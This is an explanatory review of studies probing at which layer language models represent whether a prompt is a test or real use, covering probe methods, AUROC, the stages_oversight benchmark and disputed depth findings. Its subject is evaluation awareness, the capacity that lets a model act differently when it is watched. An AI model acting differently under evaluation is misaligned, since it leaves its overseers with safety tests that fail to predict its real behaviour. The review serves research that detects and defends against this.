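# At what depth language models represent facts about their own situation

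## How layers, probes and depth profiles work

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Much of that text has little to do with the question the model has to answer. A chat assistant's input may start with a message from its operator that gives the date, the assistant's name and a line about the user. The style of a request can also show that it comes from a benchmark rather than from somebody who wants help. Situational facts are facts like these about the model's own circumstances. Task content is what the prompt asks about and whatever is needed to answer it.

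The situational fact researchers have studied most is whether the model is being tested or in real use. If a model behaves differently in the two settings, safety tests don't reliably predict its behavior in real use. A model that distinguishes between them, whether in its words or only in its internal activity, is usually said to have evaluation awareness. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and a few studies have examined how deep in the stack such situational facts appear. Their results conflict, partly because depth is hard to measure.

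### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, that list is 4,096 numbers long. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, and the layers change it step by step. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens (never later ones). The second, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token's vector by itself. Both add their result to the running vector, and this is where the name "residual stream" comes from: a layer, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, adds to its input and does not replace it. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$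 for what that layer computes,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The final state is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added. Whatever an early layer adds can stay in place for all the later ones, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

The models in this literature have between about 16 and 80 layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of 16 and layer 30 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.375, but the second follows five times as many layers of processing, and equal relative depths don't necessarily correspond to the same stage of processing. Numbering conventions also differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) counts the embedding as layer 0. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With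 Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) counts from 1 and records the input to each layer, so its "layer 1" is the embedding before any processing. An offset of one layer changes the relative depth by about 0.06 in a 16-layer model, but only about 0.01 in an 80-layer model.

### Facts in the prompt and facts the model must infer

Suppose a system message reads "Today is 3 March 2026. Your name is Juniper. The user is a nurse." The user then asks for 48 + 27.

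| Item | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | situational fact | stated |
| The assistant is Juniper | situational fact | stated |
| The user is a nurse | situational fact | stated |
| 48, 27 and the plus sign | task content | stated |
| 75 | task content | the model must work it out |
| Whether this is a test | situational fact | the model must infer it |

When a prompt states a person's profession, the embedding of "nurse" already differs from the embedding of "lawyer" before any layer has run. A classifier that reads only that token can identify the profession at depth 0, so its success is not evidence about the model. At the last token of the prompt, the initial vector represents only that token, and a classifier can find the profession there only if attention has carried the information over. A depth result for a stated fact therefore mostly shows at which layer attention moves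 the information to the token being read.

The example doesn't state whether the prompt is a test. If the model registers the difference at all, it has to infer it from cues, such as a bare sum under a rather canned persona. The distinction between stated and inferred facts isn't sharp, since an operator could write that an evaluator is present, but it determines what an early reading means and which task content makes a fair comparison. The date should be compared with the 48, because both are stated in the prompt, and whether the prompt is a test should be compared with the 75, because the model has to work out both.

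*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) restates the standard result that no internal representation holds more information about a target than the input does. The layers can only rearrange that information until a very simple classifier can pick it up. Garg concludes that a classifier's score means little without a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the target without the model. Even a high score may reflect only simple cues in the text.

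### Probes

The simple classifier is usually a linear probe. It scores an activation, here the running vector at one layer and one token, by projecting it onto a single direction. There are two common ways to find that direction.

The first is a subtraction. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, wrote pairs of short exchanges that differ only in the answer. Both members of a pair ask "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", and one answers yes where the other answers no. They recorded the activation at the answer token, and they balanced the options so that "yes" was (A) as often as (B), which keeps the letter itself out of the result. With $n$ pairs and $a_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$, the contrastive direction and the score of a new prompt $x$ are

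$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{real}})\right), \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}, \qquad s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)\cdot \hat v_\ell.$$

If activations had only two numbers, subtracting a real-use average of (2, −2) from a test average of (5, 2) would give (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a new activation of (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The method needs very little data, and Heidari and colleagues use just 16 pairs, in which one version addresses the model as a real user would and the other as an AI evaluator would. They subtract in the opposite order, so a high score in their work means real use.

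The second way is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ to labelled examples:

$$P(\text{test}\mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}.$$

Logistic regression adjusts the probe's weights until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The contrastive direction depends only on two averages, whereas logistic regression can use any weighted combination of the activation's numbers that separates the classes. This makes it more powerful but also more likely to fit irrelevant differences between them. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,076 prompts per class. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, about twice the number of examples, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training set, even a random one, and only scores on held-out prompts are informative.

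It is not very clear whether the difference of averages or logistic regression works better on unfamiliar prompts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes for the true answer on easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". Averaged over models and datasets, the difference of averages recovered 69% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and logistic regression recovered 68%.

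A prompt has many tokens and a probe scores one activation at a time, so somebody has to choose a reading position. One option is the last token, which is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. The other is to score every token and take the mean,

$$s_\ell^{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_\ell^{i}(x)\cdot \hat v_\ell,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The two behave very differently near the input. If every prompt ends in the same formatting token, then before the first layer the last-token vectors are identical and no probe can tell the prompts apart. The mean, by contrast, already includes every word of the prompt at depth 0, so a difference in vocabulary is enough to produce a signal there. Heidari and colleagues found one model, Nemotron3-49B, whose results by layer look quite different under the two readings.

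Some studies mix the two. Manek builds the direction at the answer token, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but scores prompts by the mean over all tokens. Manek warns that the sign of the score then has no straightforward meaning, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is "more test-like".

### AUROC and the depth profile

Nearly all of these studies measure how well a probe separates tests from real use with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real-use prompt, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real-use prompts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each test prompt with each real-use prompt gives nine pairs. The test prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all three real-use prompts,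 and the ones at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The test prompt scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off and stays the same under any rescaling that preserves that order. This helps when comparing layers, because their activations differ in size. However, AUROC doesn't measure how well a particular cut-off works. In the example, a cut-off at 0.5 would miss one test and raise one false alarm. A layer that ranks prompts well may still have no cut-off that works on a new set of prompts.

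Reversing the direction changes an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.22, but the separation is the same with the labels swapped. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore plots the AUROC's distance from 0.5 instead of the AUROC itself.

Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a depth profile, a plot of probe performance against layer or relative depth. The layer with the highest score is the peak layer. Chaudhary and colleagues plotted such profiles for 15 models from four families, and Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes on a single 80-layer model, one per layer for each of six training sets. Most claims about depth use only the profile's peak, but even a nearly flat profile has a peak, and choosing the best of many layers introduces its own errors.

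### The stages_oversight prompts

Most of the depth results come from one set of prompts, the "stages_oversight" part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to measure what models can tell about themselves and their circumstances. This part has 400 items, 200 from tests and 200 from deployment (real use), so the AUROC is based on 40,000 pairs of one test item and one deployment item. One item reads "could you write me a lecture about Critical path method (CPM)?" Each item's label records whether it came from a test or from deployment, which the model has to infer.

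Simple features of the text do slightly better than chance on these items. Nguyen and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.584 from prompt length alone and 0.598 from a count of special characters, compared with 0.816 from their probe built from yes-and-no pairs. Random directions gave 0.517. Their best score, 0.829, deserves less weight because they trained that probe on 280 items from the same benchmark. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek used the same 400 items, and so did *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Any quirk of these prompts would affect all four studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

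A prompt's origin label also doesn't show how the model interpreted the prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its identity, it printed the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, but on only 2.8% of prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Both benchmarks would be labelled "test" by origin. The model also printed the symbol on 14.8% of real user conversations. The symbol is a trained behaviour and may not match what an ordinary model registers, but the gap between the two benchmarks is too large to ignore. A probe that sorts prompts perfectly by origin could still be poor at identifying which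 ones the model treats as tests.

### Reading a fact and using it

A probe shows that a simple classifier can recover a fact from a layer's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the fact at that layer. In the example prompt, the user's profession may well be readable at every depth while the model adds 48 and 27, though the sum is 75 whatever the user's profession. A late peak is also ambiguous. As Manek points out, the model may compute the distinction late, or the distinction may have been present earlier in a form no linear probe could detect.

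Settling the question requires an intervention such as steering, which adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. Nayan and colleagues steered three models one layer at a time, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.017. But steering several layers of another model at once clearly changed its behaviour.

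## The view that models register a test in the first half of the network

On one reading of the depth profiles, a model registers a test in the first half of its layers. Most of the evidence comes from a detailed study of one large model and a survey of 35 smaller ones. If these studies are right, the information is present through most of the network, and later layers could use it in computing the output.

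### Layers 23 and 24 of Llama-3.3-70B

The claim dates from July 2025, when Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) published *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They searched all 80 layers of Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for directions that separate test prompts from real ones. This was probably the first search of its kind. Two months earlier, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) had probed every layer of three models, but to detect whether a passage of the model's own reasoning expresses a suspicion that the user is testing it.

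Nguyen and colleagues scored their 480 probes on the stages_oversight prompts and kept the best layer for each of the six training sets. The four strongest were these:

| Training set | Entries | What the items ask | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stages_oversight items, right and wrong answers | 280 | whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment | 24 | 0.829 |
| Yes-and-no pairs | 203 | whether the model is under evaluation | 23 | 0.816 |
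| Factual statements | 612 | whether a plain statement of fact is true | 23 | 0.795 |
| Exercises and user requests | 538 | which of two prompts comes from a test | 24 | 0.794 |

The other two sets did worse. One reuses the stages_oversight items but contrasts the answers "testing" and "deployment" instead of right and wrong answers. In the other, each item gives an instruction such as "If you are being tested, choose (A)", followed by two harmless sentences to choose between.

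Layers 23 and 24, out of 80, have a relative depth of about 0.3. The four training sets contain quite different questions, yet all four lead to these two neighbouring layers, which is hard to attribute to chance. This agreement is the best evidence in the study. The scores are also well above those from prompt length, special characters and random directions.

An AUROC of 0.816 is too low for a reliable detector. *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, a poster on the same study, reports a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.86 at the best cut-off. With 200 prompts in each class, the layer-23 probe classified about 310 of the 400 correctly, but Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues tuned the cut-off on those same prompts.

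The probe did generalize to some safety tests it was not trained on. It classified as tests all of the prompts in which a stock trader has to account for an illegal trade and 94% of those in which a model is asked to hide its abilities, but only 37% of a set of short role-plays that reward lying. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this figure is lower because the role-plays are more concise and closer to real situations.

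### The survey of 35 open models

Nayan and colleagues (June 2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and trained probes on 35 of them. For each of these 35, they divided the number of the layer with the highest AUROC on stages_oversight by the model's total number of layers. The median was 0.46, just under halfway through the network. The highest score in the survey, 0.860, came from layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models.

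They interpret this as a sign that models process test cues early and that deeper layers then transform those cues into task-specific features. The survey measured the early processing, but the later transformation is a conjecture because they didn't probe for task features.

The survey also suggests that the internal signal doesn't depend on the model being able to report it. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether a transcript came from an evaluation, those with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing. Probes on models of that size scored between 0.66 and 0.86. The two measurements use different prompts, so the size of the gap means little, but the probes did better in nearly every model.

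### Before the answer

The practical inference from these results is that the signal exists before the model has worked out its answer. This is certainly true in one sense, because both studies read activations from the prompt, before the model writes anything. Even a peak in the last layer would therefore come before the written answer.

The depth at which a signal appears limits what the model can do with it. When the model generates a new token, each layer's attention reads the earlier tokens' vectors as they were on entering that layer. In an 80-layer model, 56 layers can read a distinction that first appears in the output of layer 24, but only nine can read one that first appears in the output of layer 71. An early signal therefore has far more opportunities to influence the answer, though the model may not use them.

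A stronger version of the inference is that the model registers the test at an earlier layer than the one where it settles the answer. Testing this would require training a second probe on the same prompts to predict the answer, which neither study did.

Two other experiments looked at what a model goes on to write and found a weaker signal before the writing began. Abdelnabi and Salem probed QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, at several positions. A probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished suspicious passages of reasoning from ordinary ones with 71% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe averaged over the passage itself reached 95%. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict when their specially trained model would print its symbol for a test. The best position was just before the model began to reason, which fits the early view, but the best of their ten probes had a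 median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks and was indistinguishable from chance on two of them. So some of the signal is present before the model starts writing, but it predicts what the model will write much less well than the headline scores suggest.

### Layer 71 and the factual statements

Nguyen and colleagues cite the "lower performance of probes in later layers" as evidence for their claim about early layers, but their example, an AUROC of 0.642 at layer 71, doesn't support it. That score is the lowest of the six they selected, and each of the six is the best of 80 layers for its training set. So for one of the two weak training sets, layer 71 did at least as well as every other layer, including 23 and 24, which taken by itself is a late peak.

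The figures of 0.816 at layer 23 and 0.642 at layer 71 come from probes that differ in training data as well as layer. A fair comparison would keep the data fixed and compare the yes-and-no probes at the two layers. Nguyen and colleagues trained both of these probes but don't use that comparison in their argument.

They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem as evidence that evaluation awareness is linear and sits in early layers. That work supports the claim about linearity but contradicts the one about depth. Accuracy was lower in early layers than in later ones, and Abdelnabi and Salem chose layers 62 and 63, among the last in their models, for steering. This is not strong evidence against the early view, however, because they probed passages in which the model had already written something like "the user might be testing my compliance", and recognising a suspicion in the model's own words is a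 different task from inferring a test from a prompt.

The 612 factual statements are a more serious difficulty, because they are about things like whether cells are the complex units of life and have nothing to do with testing. A probe trained on them still scored 0.795, and it peaked at layer 23 like the probe trained on questions about evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues also built a "contextless" probe from only the difference between yes and no answers, and it reached 0.682, more than half of the way from chance to 0.816. Perhaps layers 23 and 24 are where Llama-3.3-70B represents "yes" or "true" most cleanly, and test prompts happen to differ from real ones along a similar direction. In that case the agreement between training sets, which looked like the best evidence for the view, would show where the model represents a much more general distinction. This can't be the whole explanation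 of the score, because the yes-and-no pairs add something beyond the contextless probe, but it could still explain the depth at which the probes peak.

### How many models peak past the midpoint

Nayan and colleagues write that "very few models" reach their best probe performance past the midpoint of the network. This is unlikely given the median depth of 0.46, because half of the models must lie at or above that depth, and nearly all of those would have to fall just below 0.5.

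Their full results show that they are not. The per-model table has 36 rows, because it counts each Qwen3 model twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. Dividing each best layer by the number of layers listed gives the following:

| Models | Rows | Median relative depth | Past the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 12 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 12 | 0.39 | 2 |
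| Qwen3, both modes | 10 | 0.26 | 4 |
| Phi-4 reasoning models | 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| All | 36 | 0.42 | 15 |

Of the 36 rows, 20 have their peak in the first half of the network, one has it exactly in the middle, and 15 have it in the second half, which is too many to call "very few". Tossing a coin for each of the 35 rows outside the middle would give a split at least this uneven about half of the time. The peaks are also widely scattered, with ten in the first fifth of the network and eight in the last fifth.

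However, the table better supports a version of the view limited to instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to follow requests as well as to predict text. Ten of the 12 instruction-tuned models peak in the first half of the network, eight of them between 0.34 and 0.44. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, peak at widely varying depths, and five of the 12 peak in the last tenth. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at 0.3, is also instruction-tuned. Heidari and colleagues found a compatible pattern in two Olmo models, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The probes separated tests from real use better after the first round of instruction tuning, and the direction hardly changed in later rounds. Since people mostly test and deploy instruction-tuned models, the narrower view would lose little practical value. But the pattern appears only after sorting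 the results by model type, and nobody has yet tested it on new models.

The best layer may also not be a stable property of a model. Qwen3-14B peaks at layer 33 of 39 with reasoning mode off and at layer 6 with it on, though the weights are identical and the AUROCs are close (0.684 and 0.696). The same switch moves Qwen3-8B's peak from layer 20 to layer 4. When two distant layers score nearly equally well, a small change in the prompt's formatting can determine which one scores highest.

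The reported peak may also not be the layer that best separates the two kinds of prompt. A layer that ranks them the wrong way round has an AUROC below 0.5, so a search for the highest value misses it however well it separates them. In 12 of the 36 rows, the average AUROC over all layers is below 0.5 although the best layer is well above it, so some layers must rank the prompts the wrong way round.

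Nayan and colleagues ran further checks on ten Gemma models. Rewording the stages_oversight prompts moved the best layer by at most two layers, so the peaks aren't just noise. But on a different set of prompts, which varies format and purpose separately, four of the ten peaks moved by more than half of the network. Gemma-3-12B's peak moved from layer 46 to layer 2, and its instruction-tuned version's peak moved from layer 16 to layer 47, the last one. Gemma-3-4B-Instruct's peak also moved to its last layer. Both of these instruction-tuned models belong to the cluster between 0.34 and 0.44, so that cluster may partly reflect the benchmark.

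### One recipe and one benchmark

The two main studies share a benchmark and a probe recipe. Nayan and colleagues took the recipe from Nguyen and colleagues, including the step of averaging scores over all the tokens of a prompt. The survey therefore shows that early peaks occur in other models, but not that they would still appear with a different recipe. The averaging is especially concerning for the ten peaks in the first fifth of the network, which may reflect little more than vocabulary.

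Heidari and colleagues ran a more independent check. They built their direction from other pairs, read it at the last token, and compared prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, with real conversations. All six of their models scored above 0.7 at the best layer. Two appendices in their paper give contradictory depths for the peaks of the same five models, "early-to-middle depth" in one and "middle-to-end depth" in the other.

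The clearest outside support comes from a forum post of June 2026, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and pairs of prompts that differed only in a short phrase indicating a test or real use. With familiar phrases, a probe at layer 24 of 32 scored about 0.99. With new phrases it fell to 0.635, no better than the post's baselines, while probes at layers 8, 12 and 14 scored 0.910, 0.898 and 0.865. The late probe had apparently fitted the particular phrases, and the earlier ones had picked up something more general. Nayan and colleagues also found that layer 12 was the best layer of the same model, using different prompts and a different training set. However, this is only one model, and the phrases more or less announce the setting, so the experiment is better evidence of how a model carries a stated fact than of how it infers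 that it is being tested.

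## The view that the depth changes with model size, family and reading position

The peaks that Nayan and colleagues found are scattered through the network, possibly because there is no single depth to find. In June 2026 Manek proposed that the depth shifts with model size. In two model families, small models separated tests from real use best near their last layers, while large models did so earlier, in some cases near their first layers. In August 2026 Heidari and colleagues described a model whose depth profile changes when the probe reads a different part of the prompt. If size, family and reading position all matter, a claim that models register tests in the first half of the network is incomplete without all three.

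### The power-law claim

Manek set out to test an earlier claim about size. In September 2025 Chaudhary, Su and colleagues had argued in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. They took the best probe from each model and plotted the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 against the model's number of parameters, $N$. A power law has the form

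$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| = c\,N^{k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. With $k = 0.1$, for example, a model ten times as large would have a distance about 1.26 times as large. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law has to break down at some size.

The evidence for the law is fairly thin. It consists of a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line, and Chaudhary and colleagues report neither the exponent nor how well the curve fits. They report 15 models but name ten outside the Qwen family: five Gemma 3, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so a family whose scores rise and then fall with size would mostly go unnoticed.

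Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, but left it out. Its scores didn't rise with size, and its best layers were at different depths from the other families', often late in the network. They suspected contamination, meaning that the models had seen benchmark material in training, but, as Manek points out, the evidence they cite comes from mathematics benchmarks. Leaving out a family because its results look anomalous also makes the remaining trend look more regular than it is. The exclusion doesn't seem to have been part of the original plan, because a forum post on the same project by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, still lists Qwen and Llama as the families they will examine.

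Manek checked the stages_oversight prompts for contamination. In one test, each model was given the first 60% of a question to continue, and Manek measured the overlap between the continuation and the real ending on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models scored between 0.114 and 0.158, with no clear gap between Qwen and the rest. In a second test, Manek compared how predictable these questions and a matched set from the same dataset were for each model. Memorisation should make the benchmark more predictable than the matched set, but it was less predictable for every model. The matched set shares some questions with the benchmark, which weakens the comparison. Still, simple memorisation seems an unlikely explanation for Qwen's results.

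### Manek's eleven models

Manek applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. In the table, the peak layer is the reported depth multiplied by the model's number of layers. The last column shows how often the model was right when Manek asked it directly whether each prompt came from a test. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth | AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
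|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 8 | 0.330 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 27 | 0.960 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 35 | 0.970 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15 or 16 | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 23 | 0.885 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 41 | 0.976 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
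| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 14 | 0.304 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12 | 0.430 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

The AUROCs contradict the power law. Qwen's score rises up to 3 billion parameters, drops at 7 billion and then partly recovers, while Gemma's falls at every step. The highest score belongs to Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models. It exceeds the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues got from a 70-billion-parameter Llama with the same yes-and-no pairs and test prompts. Size may have a weak effect on models' outputs. When Nayan and colleagues had 37 models classify transcripts, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning had a larger effect, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family.

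Manek's main finding is that the peak in Qwen 2.5 moves from the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to the very beginning at 14 and 32 billion, with the 7-billion model in between. The jump is large, but the trend is uncertain. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit it, peaking at a depth of 0.33, and Manek suggests that the late peak only develops above that size. Across all six sizes, the rank correlation between size and depth is −0.54. Randomly shuffling the six depths gives a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

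The shift in Gemma 2 is smaller and depends on a single model. The peak moves slightly later between 2 and 9 billion parameters, then moves earlier at 27 billion, to a relative depth of 0.304. The best of the 27-billion model's 46 layers reaches an AUROC of only 0.586, about what prompt length alone achieves on these prompts, so its position means very little. Llama 3.2 shows no shift, but a comparison of two neighbouring sizes would be unlikely to reveal one.

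Depth also doesn't predict what the models can report. In Qwen, the two models with late peaks have the strongest probes but do no better than guessing when asked, while the two with very early peaks do somewhat better. Gemma shows the opposite pattern, since the 2-billion model peaks late and gives the most accurate answers of all 11. (Llama-3.2-1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, so its accuracy is hard to compare.)

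### A peak before the first layer

Manek tentatively suggests that small models rely on local, surface-level cues, which become linearly separable only after a lot of processing. Large models would instead encode the distinction "more abstractly as a property of global prompt context", which a probe can find in early layers.

Qwen2.5-14B's early peak may have a much simpler explanation. Its peak depth of 0.021 is 1/48, which puts the peak at layer 1, the embeddings in Manek's numbering. No attention has run by then, and Qwen models represent word order only inside attention, so each vector depends only on its own token. Manek doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the description of the method.

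It also determines what the probe's direction must be. Manek records the training activations at the answer letter, so before the first layer each one is simply the embedding of "A" or "B", written here as $e_A$ and $e_B$. If the answer labelled as a test is A in a share $p$ of the pairs, the difference between the two averages is

$$v = \big(p\,e_A + (1-p)\,e_B\big) - \big((1-p)\,e_A + p\,e_B\big) = (2p-1)(e_A - e_B).$$

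Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters, so $p$ should be close to one half. The difference would be zero if $p$ were exactly one half, but 203 pairs can't be split evenly. The most even split, 102 to 101, leaves a difference of 1/203 of $e_A - e_B$. The method then rescales this small difference to length 1, which produces a direction that runs between the letters A and B and has nothing to do with tests.

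Averaging over tokens before the first layer gives each word a fixed weight, so a prompt's score depends only on how often each word appears in it. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would get the same score. A weighted word count could still reach an AUROC of 0.754 if the two kinds of prompt use different words, and they probably do. *Revising Stages-Oversight Reveals Greater Situational Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes the benchmark as a contrast between prompts such as benchmark questions and real user inputs. Nayan and colleagues reproduce a test prompt that includes the labels "Choices:" and "Answer:", which few people would type in a chat.

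If this is right, the peak at layer 1 reflects individual words rather than an abstract representation of the whole prompt, because the model has not yet combined words at that point.

Manek states that the layer numbers start at 1, but they may start at 0. The three latest peaks in the table are at layers 27 of 28, 35 of 36 and 41 of 42. If the numbers start at 1, three models from two families all peak exactly one layer before the last, which would be an odd coincidence. If the code numbers the layers from 0, as many programs do, all three peak at the last layer Manek measured, which is more natural for a score that climbs toward the end. The peak of Qwen2.5-14B would then come after one layer of processing and that of Qwen2.5-32B after two. One round of attention would let the letter's vector take in part of the question, so the direction could reflect something about testing. But the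 average over a prompt's tokens would probably still depend mostly on individual words and short phrases. Manek places these early peaks in "the first few transformer blocks", which doesn't settle where the numbering starts.

Scoring the same 400 prompts with random directions at the embeddings would be an easy way to measure how much of the 0.754 comes from vocabulary. Comparing layer 1 across all the Qwen models would also help, since a peak can move without any change in the early layers. Qwen2.5-3B peaked at layer 35 with a score of 0.792, but it could also have scored 0.754 at layer 1, as the 14-billion model did. If so, the shift would mean that the late layers of larger models do worse under this recipe, while their early layers are no better at registering tests.

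Manek's practical advice holds either way. If the signal is available in the first few layers, making a test more intellectually demanding will do little to disguise it, so test designers should pay attention to surface features such as wording and format. This is even clearer if the early signal is little more than vocabulary.

### Does size matter in other families?

Nayan and colleagues didn't test for a shift with size, but they probed several sizes in most of their families with nearly the same method. Arranged by size, their peaks lie at these depths:

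| Models | Billions of parameters | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, base | 2, 9 | 0.64, 0.10 |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2, 9 | 0.88, 0.10 |
| Gemma 3, base | 1, 4, 12 | 0.64, 0.97, 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 1, 4, 12 | 0.44, 0.39, 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2, base | 1, 3 | 0.93, 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2, instruction-tuned | 1, 3 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| Qwen2, base | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 1.00, 0.19, 1.00 |
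| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.39, 0.37, 0.85 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.52, 0.37, 0.11, 0.57, 0.85 |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.52, 0.07, 0.14, 0.11, 0.15 |

From the smallest to the largest model, the peak moves earlier in five rows, moves later in four, and ends at the same depth in one. Qwen3's peak moves earlier or later depending on its reasoning mode. So the peak does not consistently shift with size among models of up to 14 billion parameters.

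The evidence for Manek's view is stronger among larger models. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B also peaked at layer 2 and Gemma-3-27B at layer 3, but they treated both as anomalies. Including Gemma-2-27B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Nguyen and colleagues studied, four models above 25 billion parameters have a reported peak layer with this method, and all four peak in the first third of the network. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and all the results come from the same benchmark and from probe scores averaged over the prompt.

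Studies of the same model sometimes agree closely. Manek and Nayan et al. both found the peak at layer 6 in Llama-3.2-1B (AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.860) and at layer 12 in Llama-3.2-3B (0.694 and 0.696), though Nayan et al. used the instruction-tuned versions. Because both studies used the same procedure and benchmark, their agreement mainly shows that the result is reproducible.

That makes the disagreement over Gemma-2-9B more puzzling. Manek found its peak at layer 41, with an AUROC of 0.660, while Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4, with 0.755 for the base model and 0.707 for the instruction-tuned one. Layer 4 scored at most 0.660 in Manek's run, so a near tie between the two layers can't explain the disagreement. The two teams must have treated the model or the prompts differently, possibly in the formatting. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, which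 are the markup that separates the turns of a conversation, and the default one gave substantially higher peaks than the other two.

### Last token or average

Heidari and colleagues read the probe at the last token of the prompt. The chat template ends every prompt with the same formatting, so vocabulary alone can't produce an early peak there.

They tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, drawing 100 MASK prompts and 100 real conversations for each of ten runs. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so the separation is specific to their probe. They give two conflicting accounts of where five of the six models peak, but both include the middle of the network and neither puts the peaks in the first few layers. Three of these five models have 31 or 32 billion parameters, so large size doesn't push the peak to the start of the network when the probe reads the last token.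 This suggests that the very early peaks in large Qwen models depend on averaging over tokens, though the comparison is indirect because Manek used different models and prompts.

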